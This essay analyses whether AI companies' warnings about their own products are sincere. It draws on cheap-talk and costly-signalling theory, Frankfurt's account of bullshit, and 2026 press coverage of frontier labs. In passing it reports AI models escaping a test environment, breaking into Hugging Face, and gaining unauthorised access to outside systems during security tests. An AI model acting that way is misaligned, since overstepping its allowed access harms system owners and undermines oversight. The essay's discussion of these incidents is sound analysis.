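# How people judge whether an AI company's safety warnings are sincere

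## What is being judged when a company warns about its own product

AI companies regularly warn that the technology they sell could cause serious harm, and could even kill everyone. The best-known warnings come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. These warnings are hard to judge because the people who give them know the technology better than outsiders do, and most of them also profit from it. Legislators, investors and ordinary readers have had to decide whether these people mean what they say, and the question became hard to avoid in the autumn of 2026.

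In September of that year Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), backed him and put the chance above 10% within ten years, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger was referring to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, which he expects to arise when AI systems help to build their own successors. He called the risk from the models then on sale low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026*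 (2026). In October Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In November Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) quotes him and also reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day.

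Many commentators replied that all this was marketing. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made the case in the business press, and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. According to Daily Sabah, Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, had told reporters in June that the labs' talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing" (an IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first public share sale). This view can be called the "bullshit detector" position, which holds that outsiders should treat the warnings as sales talk because they fit the pattern.

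Others answered that the speakers mean what they say. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press admit in private that they are afraid. The Axios reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the labs, found them "increasingly spooked", and thought it reckless to dismiss them. This is the insider-plausibility position, in which people who know the labs, their staff and their history conclude that real fear best explains what the labs say.

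The dispute goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous for general release, then later released it. Altman said in 2023 that "we face existential risk", and in April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few vetted companies. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recounts all three episodes. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced preliminary IPO filings. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Coxon resigned on 8 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and he and Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Three days later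 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits.

### Belief, truth and action

When an AI company warns that its product is dangerous, whether it believes the warning, whether the warning is true, and whether the company acts on it are separate questions. A mechanic who tells a driver that her brakes are about to fail may or may not believe it, may be right or wrong, and may still drive a car with the same brakes himself. Arguments about AI often treat these questions as one: the labs are still building it, so they can't really believe it is dangerous, so it isn't. Each step in that argument needs its own evidence.

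Whether a company believes its warning is a separate question from whether the warning is true. According to the Straits Times column, when OpenAI finally distributed GPT-2, little happened except that people became curious about the company's work. That counts against the warning, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI was pretending, since people can be frightened and wrong, especially about a new kind of system.

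A warning can also be true regardless of what its drafters feel. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. A lawyer can draft such a list without having an opinion on human extinction. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights the filing's disclosure that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The narrower warning that models can enter systems without permission was therefore already true when investors read it. The incidents give less support to the wider warning about human extinction, because Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

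People can also act against their beliefs, as smokers do when they believe their doctors' warnings but keep smoking. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down. It also reports the company's figure that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. Both facts are fair grounds for criticizing the company's conduct, but they are much weaker evidence of what Amodei believes.

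### What motives can and cannot settle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the whole argument about sincerity is a distraction. On the book's question-and-answer site, under the heading *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they reply that nobody can learn from arguing about executives' schemes whether AI research is on course to kill everyone. The danger could be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable. They say the way to find out is to study the machines and the arguments about them, including arguments about whether anyone could build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

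They add that researchers with nothing to sell, themselves included, were warning against smarter-than-human AI years before the labs existed, and say they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI looked foolish. Some people outside the industry are worried today too. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 15% and called that optimistic.

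The page is right that a bad motive doesn't refute a warning, and fair in conceding that questions about profit can tell a listener something about how far to trust the executives. But most listeners can't follow its advice to go and look at the technology. Anyone with patience can examine some of the arguments, but much of the recent alarm rests on what people have seen in models that the labs have not released. The Axios reporters who urged readers to take the warnings seriously also called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Even when a lab invites inspectors, the public can still lack important evidence. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was already speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community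 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A listener in that position depends on the testimony of people inside the lab, who see what a model does and report what they think it means. A sincere report tells the listener at least how things look from the inside, and the listener can then ask how good the insider's judgement is. But if the insider would have said the same thing whatever the model had done, the listener learns nothing about the model. Experts outside the companies also give warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, told the Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent", as The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. Such warnings only partly replace insider testimony, because outside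 experts are much freer of the commercial motive but mostly have less access to unreleased models. Few people have both access and independence, so it still matters whether the people with access are sincere.

### Lying and bullshit

A charge of insincerity can mean that someone is lying or that they are bullshitting. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of the difference in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestselling book in 2005. On his account, a liar cares about the truth. He has a view of how things are and tries to make someone believe the opposite. A bullshitter picks his words for their effect and doesn't care whether they are true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants his listeners to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive them about American history.

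Bullshit can therefore be true, and nobody can expose it by checking the facts alone. Critics who call a warning marketing also need not accuse anyone of lying. To show that a lab lied, they would need evidence that its leaders privately thought their product was safe, and most accounts from inside the labs suggest the opposite. To show that a warning is bullshit, they would need signs that the company would have issued it however its models behaved, or that the company changes its message for different audiences when the facts haven't changed.

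Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that in 2023 he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and other concerns for Congress without mentioning that threat. He seems to have adjusted his message to his audience by playing down the danger. If fear were simply the best sales pitch, Congress would have been a good place to use it. The episode fits at least as well with Coxon's claim that executives tone down their views in public.

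A company can have a motive for its warnings and still care whether they are true. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a discussion among editors of the technology site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec argued that stories of runaway models serve to display capability, perhaps unintentionally, but that many of the researchers and executives who tell them may be truly worried. Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents suggested that companies had not fully mastered their models, and did not look like packaged publicity. Anthony Ha raised a doubt closer to Frankfurt's, saying that a figure like "over 10%" is a subjective probability with no calculation behind it that anyone could check. Frankfurt thought people were bound to talk bullshit when circumstances push them to speak beyond what they know. A sincerely worried person whom everyone presses for a number is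 in that position, and may give one that has little basis.

### Whose sincerity

Frankfurt wrote about individual people, but a company has founders, researchers, lawyers, a press office and lobbyists, and there is no reason to expect them all to believe the same thing. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a commercial about asking the "hard questions" of AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reported that it implied the technology could kill everybody. An advertising team chooses a line because it works on viewers, which is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, even if the founders would say the same words sincerely.

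In the autumn, while Anthropic promoted its "strongest safeguards", Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced models, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Insiders also disagree about who is most worried. Marks said that concern rises with seniority, but several employees of frontier labs told Axios that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, in a report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate, since they may describe executives at different companies.

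The question "does Anthropic believe it?" is unclear until we specify who is speaking. A workable definition is that a company's warning is sincere if the people who decided to issue it, and could have stopped it, believe what it says. By that definition, Amodei's essay is a test of Amodei's sincerity, and Hubinger's post is a test only of Hubinger's. The post is still good evidence of the mood inside the lab, but readers shouldn't treat it as the company's official view. Nor should they call the company insincere because a lobbyist who has never trained a model repeats its warning badly. A founder's sincerity also tells outsiders little about how the sales staff will behave. Defining a company's beliefs by its actions would be a tougher standard, but it would replace the question of what the company believes with the question of what it does.

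### Who is listening, and what a mistake costs them

Legislators can do serious harm by misjudging a warning in either direction. If they trust an insincere one, they may write rules that protect the established labs from competitors. Critics call this regulatory capture, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of seeking it. Legislators may also focus on the wrong dangers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. If legislators dismiss a sincere and well-founded warning, they leave the labs to police themselves just when the labs say they need policing. Politicians disagree sharply about how to respond. Trump has called the talk of risks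 to humanity a "HOAX", while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

The Business Times column observes that shareholders profit if fears of extinction are overblown, and that if the fears are right, nobody will be left to bear the loss. The risk of extinction therefore hardly affects the share price, so the jump in Anthropic's shares is poor evidence that buyers thought the warning false. Investors have more reason to consider smaller disasters, which they would survive. Anthropic told them that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and a shareholder who dismisses that as boilerplate could lose everything. Investors can also make the opposite mistake of treating a frightening story as proof of technical leadership and paying too much for the shares.

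Customers face more mundane risks. A firm that believes an exaggerated warning may buy more capability than it needs or avoid a useful tool, while one that dismisses a sound warning may give an AI agent passwords and permissions it should not have.

Employees stake their careers on their judgment of the warnings. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it was the more cautious of the two, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He later changed his mind and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). An employee may give up a good job for nothing by taking the warnings too seriously, or help build the thing they describe by dismissing them.

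The public has the least power to act on its judgement and is unfamiliar with how AI labs talk about risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People who wrongly believe the warnings live with a fear they can do little about, and may back hasty laws because of it. Wrongly dismissing the warnings means giving up the one power the public has, which is to press governments while that might still help.

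## When a warning should change a listener's mind

A safety warning gives listeners a reason to change how far they trust an AI company only if a company that believed the warning would be more likely to issue it than one that didn't. If both would say the same thing in the same circumstances, listeners learn nothing about what the company believes, however alarming the warning is. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the case of job applicants and employers. Their models apply fairly well to AI companies because in both cases one side knows something that the other must act without knowing, and the informed side cares what the other does.

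### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk when sincere and insincere senders can both send it at no expense. Most safety warnings come close, since a company can publish a blog post or give an interview for almost nothing. Listeners sometimes have good reason to believe cheap talk anyway. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with an invented applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill and can't observe Sally's ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, Rayco can simply ask her how able she is, because a lie would land her in a job she dislikes. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns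 nothing from the claim.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, gives the general result that if every type of sender prefers the same response, cheap talk can't get the listener to treat the types differently. So it matters whether an AI company that didn't believe its own warning would still want the reaction the warning gets. Such a company would want admiring press coverage and a higher share price just as much as a sincere one, but it would have little obvious reason to ask for a ban on its main line of business. Real warnings tend to get some reactions that an insincere company would want and some that it wouldn't, which is much of why people disagree about them.

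Messages that anyone can send still convey information in real markets when senders want different things. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Sellers in a hurry use round prices because they will accept less money for a quick sale. Patient sellers could use them just as easily, but avoid them because they won't make that trade.

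*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender and a listener whose interests overlap only in part. The sender knows some quantity and would like the listener to act as if it were a little higher. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the quantity lies. The ranges can be narrower when their interests are closer.

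Listeners can sometimes believe a rough warning from a lab even when they couldn't trust an exact figure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the danger of a new model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the lab always wants the public to respond as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. Exact figures would be useless, because the lab would add 0.1, listeners would subtract it, and the lab would add it again. But listeners can still believe a lab that says only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. They respond to "below" as if the danger were 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "above" as if it were 0.65. A lab that sees a danger of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. It truthfully says "below", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If the lab wanted to inflate the public's estimate by 0.25 or more, even this rough message would fail.

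When a company with a stake in how people respond says a danger is high rather than low, a listener can reasonably believe it but give little weight to whether it puts the risk at 10% or 20%.

Every cheap-talk model also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores whatever the sender says and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to choose words carefully. The "bullshit detector" position is close to this listener's strategy. Farrell and Rabin concede that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality, but they find it absurd when nobody has a reason to lie. They argue that people who share a language start from the literal meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also note that people lie less than the models assume. In one bargaining experiment, subjects who could talk first gained more from trade than self-interested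 bargainers could in theory. So a listener who discounts everything an interested party says will miss some true information.

### Costly signals

When words alone don't convince the listener, the sender can do something expensive instead. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when this works. In its example, half the workers might be worth 1 to an employer and the rest 2. The employer can't tell which are which, but it can see how much education each has. Education adds nothing to a worker's output in this model, but an amount y costs the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

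A less productive worker nets 2 − y* with the education and 1 without it, so he skips it if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y*/2 with the education and also 1 without it, so he gets it if y* is less than 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer can judge ability by the diploma.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. An act reveals sincerity when a sincere company would lose less by doing it than it would gain from being believed, while an insincere company would lose more than that gain. If B is the gain and c is the loss, the separating condition is c(sincere) < B < c(insincere). Both kinds of company will do the act if c is below B for both, and neither will if c is above B for both.

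The same act should cost a sincere company less because the company also avoids a risk it believes is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab loses $500 million in sales by delaying a model, and that a reputation for meaning its warnings is worth $300 million. A lab that thinks the model is harmless won't delay, because it would lose more in sales than the reputation is worth. A lab that is frightened of the model might value avoiding the risk at $400 million, which reduces its net cost to $100 million and makes the delay worthwhile. A delay is informative because its net cost is smaller for the frightened lab.

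The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can track one trait and not another, so a large safety budget may separate rich companies from poor ones without showing which are afraid. Employers in his model also learn over time how productive their recruits are, and correct their beliefs about diplomas. But outsiders rarely find out whether a company's founders meant what they said, so they can go on misreading a signal for years.

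Proving their honesty can also leave honest senders worse off. In Spence's model, if the two groups of workers are the same size and nobody signals, every worker earns the average, 1.5. Once signalling starts, even the more productive workers end up with less than that after paying for their education. A sincere company facing a similar trade-off could choose not to prove its sincerity.

### A worked example

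How far a warning should change a listener's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sincere company would issue it divided by the probability that an insincere one would. Imagine 200 companies, 100 sincere and 100 insincere, so that the listener starts by giving each a 0.5 chance of being sincere. Suppose a sincere company issues a warning with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Then 90 sincere companies and 60 insincere ones warn, and the chance that a company that warns is sincere is 90 out of 150, or 0.6. On these numbers, a warning should raise the listener's estimate only a little, from 0.5 to 0.6.

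Suppose some of the companies that warned go on to make a sacrifice. Sincere companies do so with probability 0.4 and insincere ones with probability 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 4. That makes 36 sincere companies and 6 insincere ones, so a listener who sees the sacrifice should raise the estimated probability of sincerity to 36 out of 42, about 0.86. Among the companies that make no sacrifice, 54 are sincere and 54 are not, so the estimate should fall back to 0.5, where it was before the warning.

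The listener learns less from inaction than from action here because most sincere companies don't act either. Seeing the act multiplies the odds of sincerity by 4, while seeing no act divides them by only 1.5. A critic who says "if they meant it, they would have done something" assumes that a sincere company would almost certainly have acted. If the probability that a sincere company acts is 0.95 rather than 0.4, a company that warns and then does nothing has only about a 0.08 chance of being sincere, while one that acts has about a 0.93 chance. Much of the disagreement over AI companies' conduct is about how likely a frightened company would be to make a particular sacrifice while its competitors carried on.

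Listeners also start with different estimates of the company's sincerity. Someone who gives it a 0.1 chance of being sincere should move to 0.4 after both the warning and the act, while someone who starts at 0.9 should move to about 0.98. They still disagree, even though they read the evidence in the same way. This is roughly the position of a sceptical columnist and a reporter who has spent months with the labs' staff.

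Repeated warnings from the same company add little evidence that it is sincere, because a company that found the first warning useful will find the later ones useful for the same reason. If each warning multiplied the odds of sincerity by 1.5, ten warnings would raise the listener's probability from 0.5 to 0.98, and any company could become credible by repeating itself. A warning from a different person with different interests is stronger evidence than another repetition.

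### When an admission is also an advertisement

People usually give extra weight to a statement that harms whoever makes it. The rule works because someone who didn't believe the statement would have little reason to make it. Suppose a carmaker has a 0.3 chance of announcing that its brakes are faulty if it believes they are, and a 0.01 chance if it believes they are sound, since faulty brakes don't attract buyers. The likelihood ratio is 30, so a listener who began at 0.5 should now be about 97% sure that the carmaker believes its own announcement.

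With AI, though, the capability that makes a model dangerous often makes it valuable too. Security firms would pay for a model that can break into secure networks, so a company that warns its model can do this is admitting a hazard and advertising power at once. An insincere company therefore has a reason to give the warning, which is why the worked example gave such a company a 0.6 chance of warning rather than 0.01. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that one public signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. An investor can see a warning as evidence of a technical lead, while a regulator sees it as evidence of a threat.

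This link between danger and capability makes a warning weaker evidence of sincerity, but it does not make it evidence of insincerity. Profit from warning makes an insincere company more likely to warn without making a sincere one less likely to. As the insincere company's chance of warning rises from the example's 0.6 towards 0.9, the listener's belief that the company is sincere after a warning falls towards 0.5, but not below it. A warning would count against a company only if insincere companies warned more often than sincere ones. That may happen if executives who are frightened keep quiet to avoid panic or regulation while those who are not talk freely, but critics who claim this need more evidence than the fact that warnings can be profitable.

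The old rule still holds for admissions that don't advertise anything. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered outside systems can be read as a boast about what they can do. Its disclosure that only a small share of its research computing went to safety work is better evidence that the company will say awkward things about itself, because that fact wouldn't make a customer want its models.

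Hard proof of a danger doesn't show that a warning is sincere either. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show by playing that she plays at least that well, but can't show that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. A lab can likewise demonstrate that its model can break into a network, but that doesn't show whether the lab's leaders are afraid of it.

Legal penalties for lying make statements more believable in some settings. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to disclosures in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. A share prospectus falls in between, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But they are much more likely to sue over a hidden risk than an exaggerated one, so the threat of a lawsuit adds more credibility to a prospectus's reassurances than to its warnings.

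### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a paper about threats between states, sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the scheme to AI in a 2023 report. It fits companies as follows.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does later conduct change the price? | Example from an AI company |
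|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to report safety evaluations |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Spending computing power on safety research |
| Installment costs | Later, at once or in stages | No | Holding back a finished model and losing sales each month |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investing in models whose workings people can inspect |

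A public promise constrains a company only to the extent that outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. Some of the voluntary commitments that several labs made to the White House in 2023 are loosely worded. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that "companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To score companies on that pledge, the study had to create its own test, which was whether a company empowered a trust and safety team that it explicitly named.

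How much a broken promise hurts a company also depends on who believed it. After Anthropic amended its core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf thought that Anthropic had always fallen short on preventing harm. Critics like her have little trust in the company to lose, so it has more to fear from disappointed admirers.

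The computing power that a lab uses for safety research is a sunk cost because the lab can't recover it, though not a pure one, since some safety work also makes a product easier to sell. CSET classes Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as an installment cost, meaning one paid over time. Quek points out that a sender can often stop paying installments early, so a company that announces a delay may also need to make a binding promise before listeners should count the delay's full cost as evidence of sincerity.

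Reducible costs work differently because a company recovers the money only if it follows through. A company that pays for inspectable models may avoid expensive failures if it inspects them before release, but it wastes the money if it releases them unexamined. The spending makes caution cheaper for the company, which gives outsiders more reason to expect it to be cautious.

Audiences seem to respond to these costs, though mostly when they are large. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and set the cost of the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, people found the threat no more believable at 2 than at 0, but much more believable at 10. Only reducible costs helped at the low level. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found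 that both tied hands and sunk costs changed how members of Israel's parliament and the public judged a country's resolve. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, however, determined players sank costs more often, but their opponents gave way no more often when they saw it. These studies all concern threats of war, so the effects may not be the same size for AI companies. The indifference to small costs makes sense, since an insincere company could easily bear them too, and they therefore don't help audiences tell which companies are sincere.

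In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to the job. An aggressive state gains more from looking harmless than a restrained one does, so it will make any sacrifice the restrained state makes and strike later. The separating condition above used the same benefit, B, for both kinds of company, which is a mistake when one kind gains more from being believed. If a reputation for sincerity brings lighter supervision, a lab that means to cut corners gains most, so a sacrifice made to earn that reputation is poor evidence of sincerity. The same sacrifice is good evidence when the reputation would bring an industry-wide slowdown, because the frightened lab gains most from that.

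Patell and Guest add that intentions can change after the signal, because new people take over or because power changes the people who have it. They also warn that a penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a state that has gained an overwhelming advantage. Both points apply to a company that expects to build superintelligence, but they matter more for predicting what the company will do later than for judging whether it believed its warning when it gave it.

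### Faked and rewarded signals

Rosenstock holds that outsiders can't detect intentions at all and should look for signals that are hard to fake. Thomson's gazelles leap high into the air when they see a predator, and a slow gazelle can't leap as high. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs with the same colours are protected too, which makes the colours a less reliable guide for predators. A page of AI ethics principles is much more like the frogs' colours than the gazelles' leap, because any company can publish one. Even if the people who wrote it mean every word, a reader can't use it to predict how the company will behave.

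Listeners have similar reasons to believe a warning that requires a sacrifice and one that is hard to fake. Rosenstock describes a model, built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players who have cheated their partners can apologise. Cooperation can survive if apologies either require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, provided the same players meet often enough. Frontier labs meet the same legislators and reporters repeatedly. Spence, by contrast, limited his model to applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. A lab has such a reputation to protect, so even a warning that requires no sacrifice carries some risk for it, but only if somebody can later expose the warning as dishonest.

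Signals also become less reliable over time. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Rosenstock applies it to any signal that people reward separately from the thing it stands for. The standard story is of a colonial government in India that paid a bounty for dead cobras and found people breeding them. Suppose that reporters and legislators begin to praise AI companies for an act that requires some sacrifice. The praise makes up for part of the sacrifice, so the probability that an insincere company does it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A listener who sees a warning followed by that act should now put the chance of sincerity at about 0.67, down from 0.86.

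Rosenstock suggests relying on a variety of indicators, and looking at what companies present to an audience as well as what they reveal in the ordinary course of business, such as through hiring, budgets and the division of computing power. A company that knows outsiders are watching these can make them look better too, but only by changing how it actually spends its money.

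## The sceptical case: how warnings can serve the company

Few people who hear an AI company's warning will study the company's hiring, budgets or use of computing power. Many rely on a simpler test, asking what the company gains from the warning. The "bullshit detector" position turns this habit into a principle, and the habit is more reasonable than people in the industry tend to admit.

A homeowner who knows nothing about roofs can still be wary of a roofer who tells her that hers may collapse, that the other firms in town are reckless, and that the council should license only roofers with his qualifications. If she knows that roofers often talk this way to people whose roofs are fine, she can doubt him without proving that her roof is sound or that he is lying. Judging his argument about rafters might leave her worse off, since he knows far more than she does and could probably persuade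 her whether or not he was right. The AI labs' warnings look similar from outside. The labs describe a danger that the public can't inspect, say that less careful competitors would make it worse, and ask for rules that they expect to be able to meet.

The sceptical case is weakest in its claim that these warnings follow a familiar pattern. Sellers of burglar alarms and insurance frighten customers about things the product protects them from, but companies whose own product is the danger have usually played it down. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the findings against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks the AI industry defends itself in a radically different way, by flooding the debate with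 future risks. If so, outsiders have little past experience to go on, and a sceptic has to explain how such an unusual warning benefits the company. Critics have proposed that it advertises the product's power, distracts from present harms, brings in rules that hold back rivals, or wins goodwill before a share sale.

### Advertising the product's power

Danger and capability go together in AI, so a warning about a product can also advertise its power. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. A customer might conclude that such a technology can also manage office email. Serazio counts the warnings as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Parmy Olson, in her column in The Straits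 Times, suggests that talking about a product's dangers may also make customers readier to believe a lab's other claims. Studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers persuade educated or sceptical audiences better when they admit the weaknesses of their own case.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling". He was responding to an Anthropic report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick paper which worries that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and adds that Ford can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport finds the idea absurd, and it is, but mainly because Ford would sell fewer trucks. That is a reason to doubt that such warnings are good marketing. Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines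 a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave oven that cooks perfectly, paralyses the whole family, and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. Smith says he would see the man out and call the FBI, and he too doubts that such warnings help sell the product.

The labs are in an easier position than either comparison suggests. Ford's trucks are already on the road and the microwave is for sale, but the extinction warnings mostly concern superintelligence, which nobody can buy yet. A customer can take Hubinger's warning as a forecast of how good the product will become and see no reason to avoid this year's version.

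Airlines can't separate the present from the future like this, because a passenger who thinks about crashes is thinking about the flight she is about to board. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Catherina Gioino (2026) writes that airlines were already keeping mountains, night flying, open water and maintenance work out of their advertisements in the 1930s. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. After a bomb brought down Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the industry stopped using the word "safe", according to an aviation security expert she cites. Gioino thinks Amodei is making the airlines' old mistake with the general public. But she also reports that Anthropic's safety-first image has reassured corporate buyers, and that engineers and investors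 see its talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence.

The advertising gain is probably real for part of the audience, but it shrinks once a company proposes to do something about the danger. Julia Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two labs' promises to slow down had alarmed some of the startups that buy from them. A startup that builds its product on a lab's models wants better models soon, so it may be unhappy to learn that the next one will be late, even if it likes hearing how powerful they are.

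### Drawing attention from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, says the real danger is "in the present", in job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power, as Daily Sabah reported in June. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies are drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so covering superintelligence leaves less of both for issues such as water use. Rules for a future technology may also cost the companies little for now, while a law on surveillance or working conditions would cost them money immediately.

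This account fits badly with Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he discussed only nearer-term concerns and didn't mention extinction. Nor did the warnings of September 2026 reduce the pressure on data centres. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that politicians seized on the Anthropic researchers' statements to call for hearings and pauses, and says that pauses in building data centres may well follow. Some incidents also involve both present harm and future risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already caused harm, and it gave a glimpse of what people who fear superintelligence have in mind.

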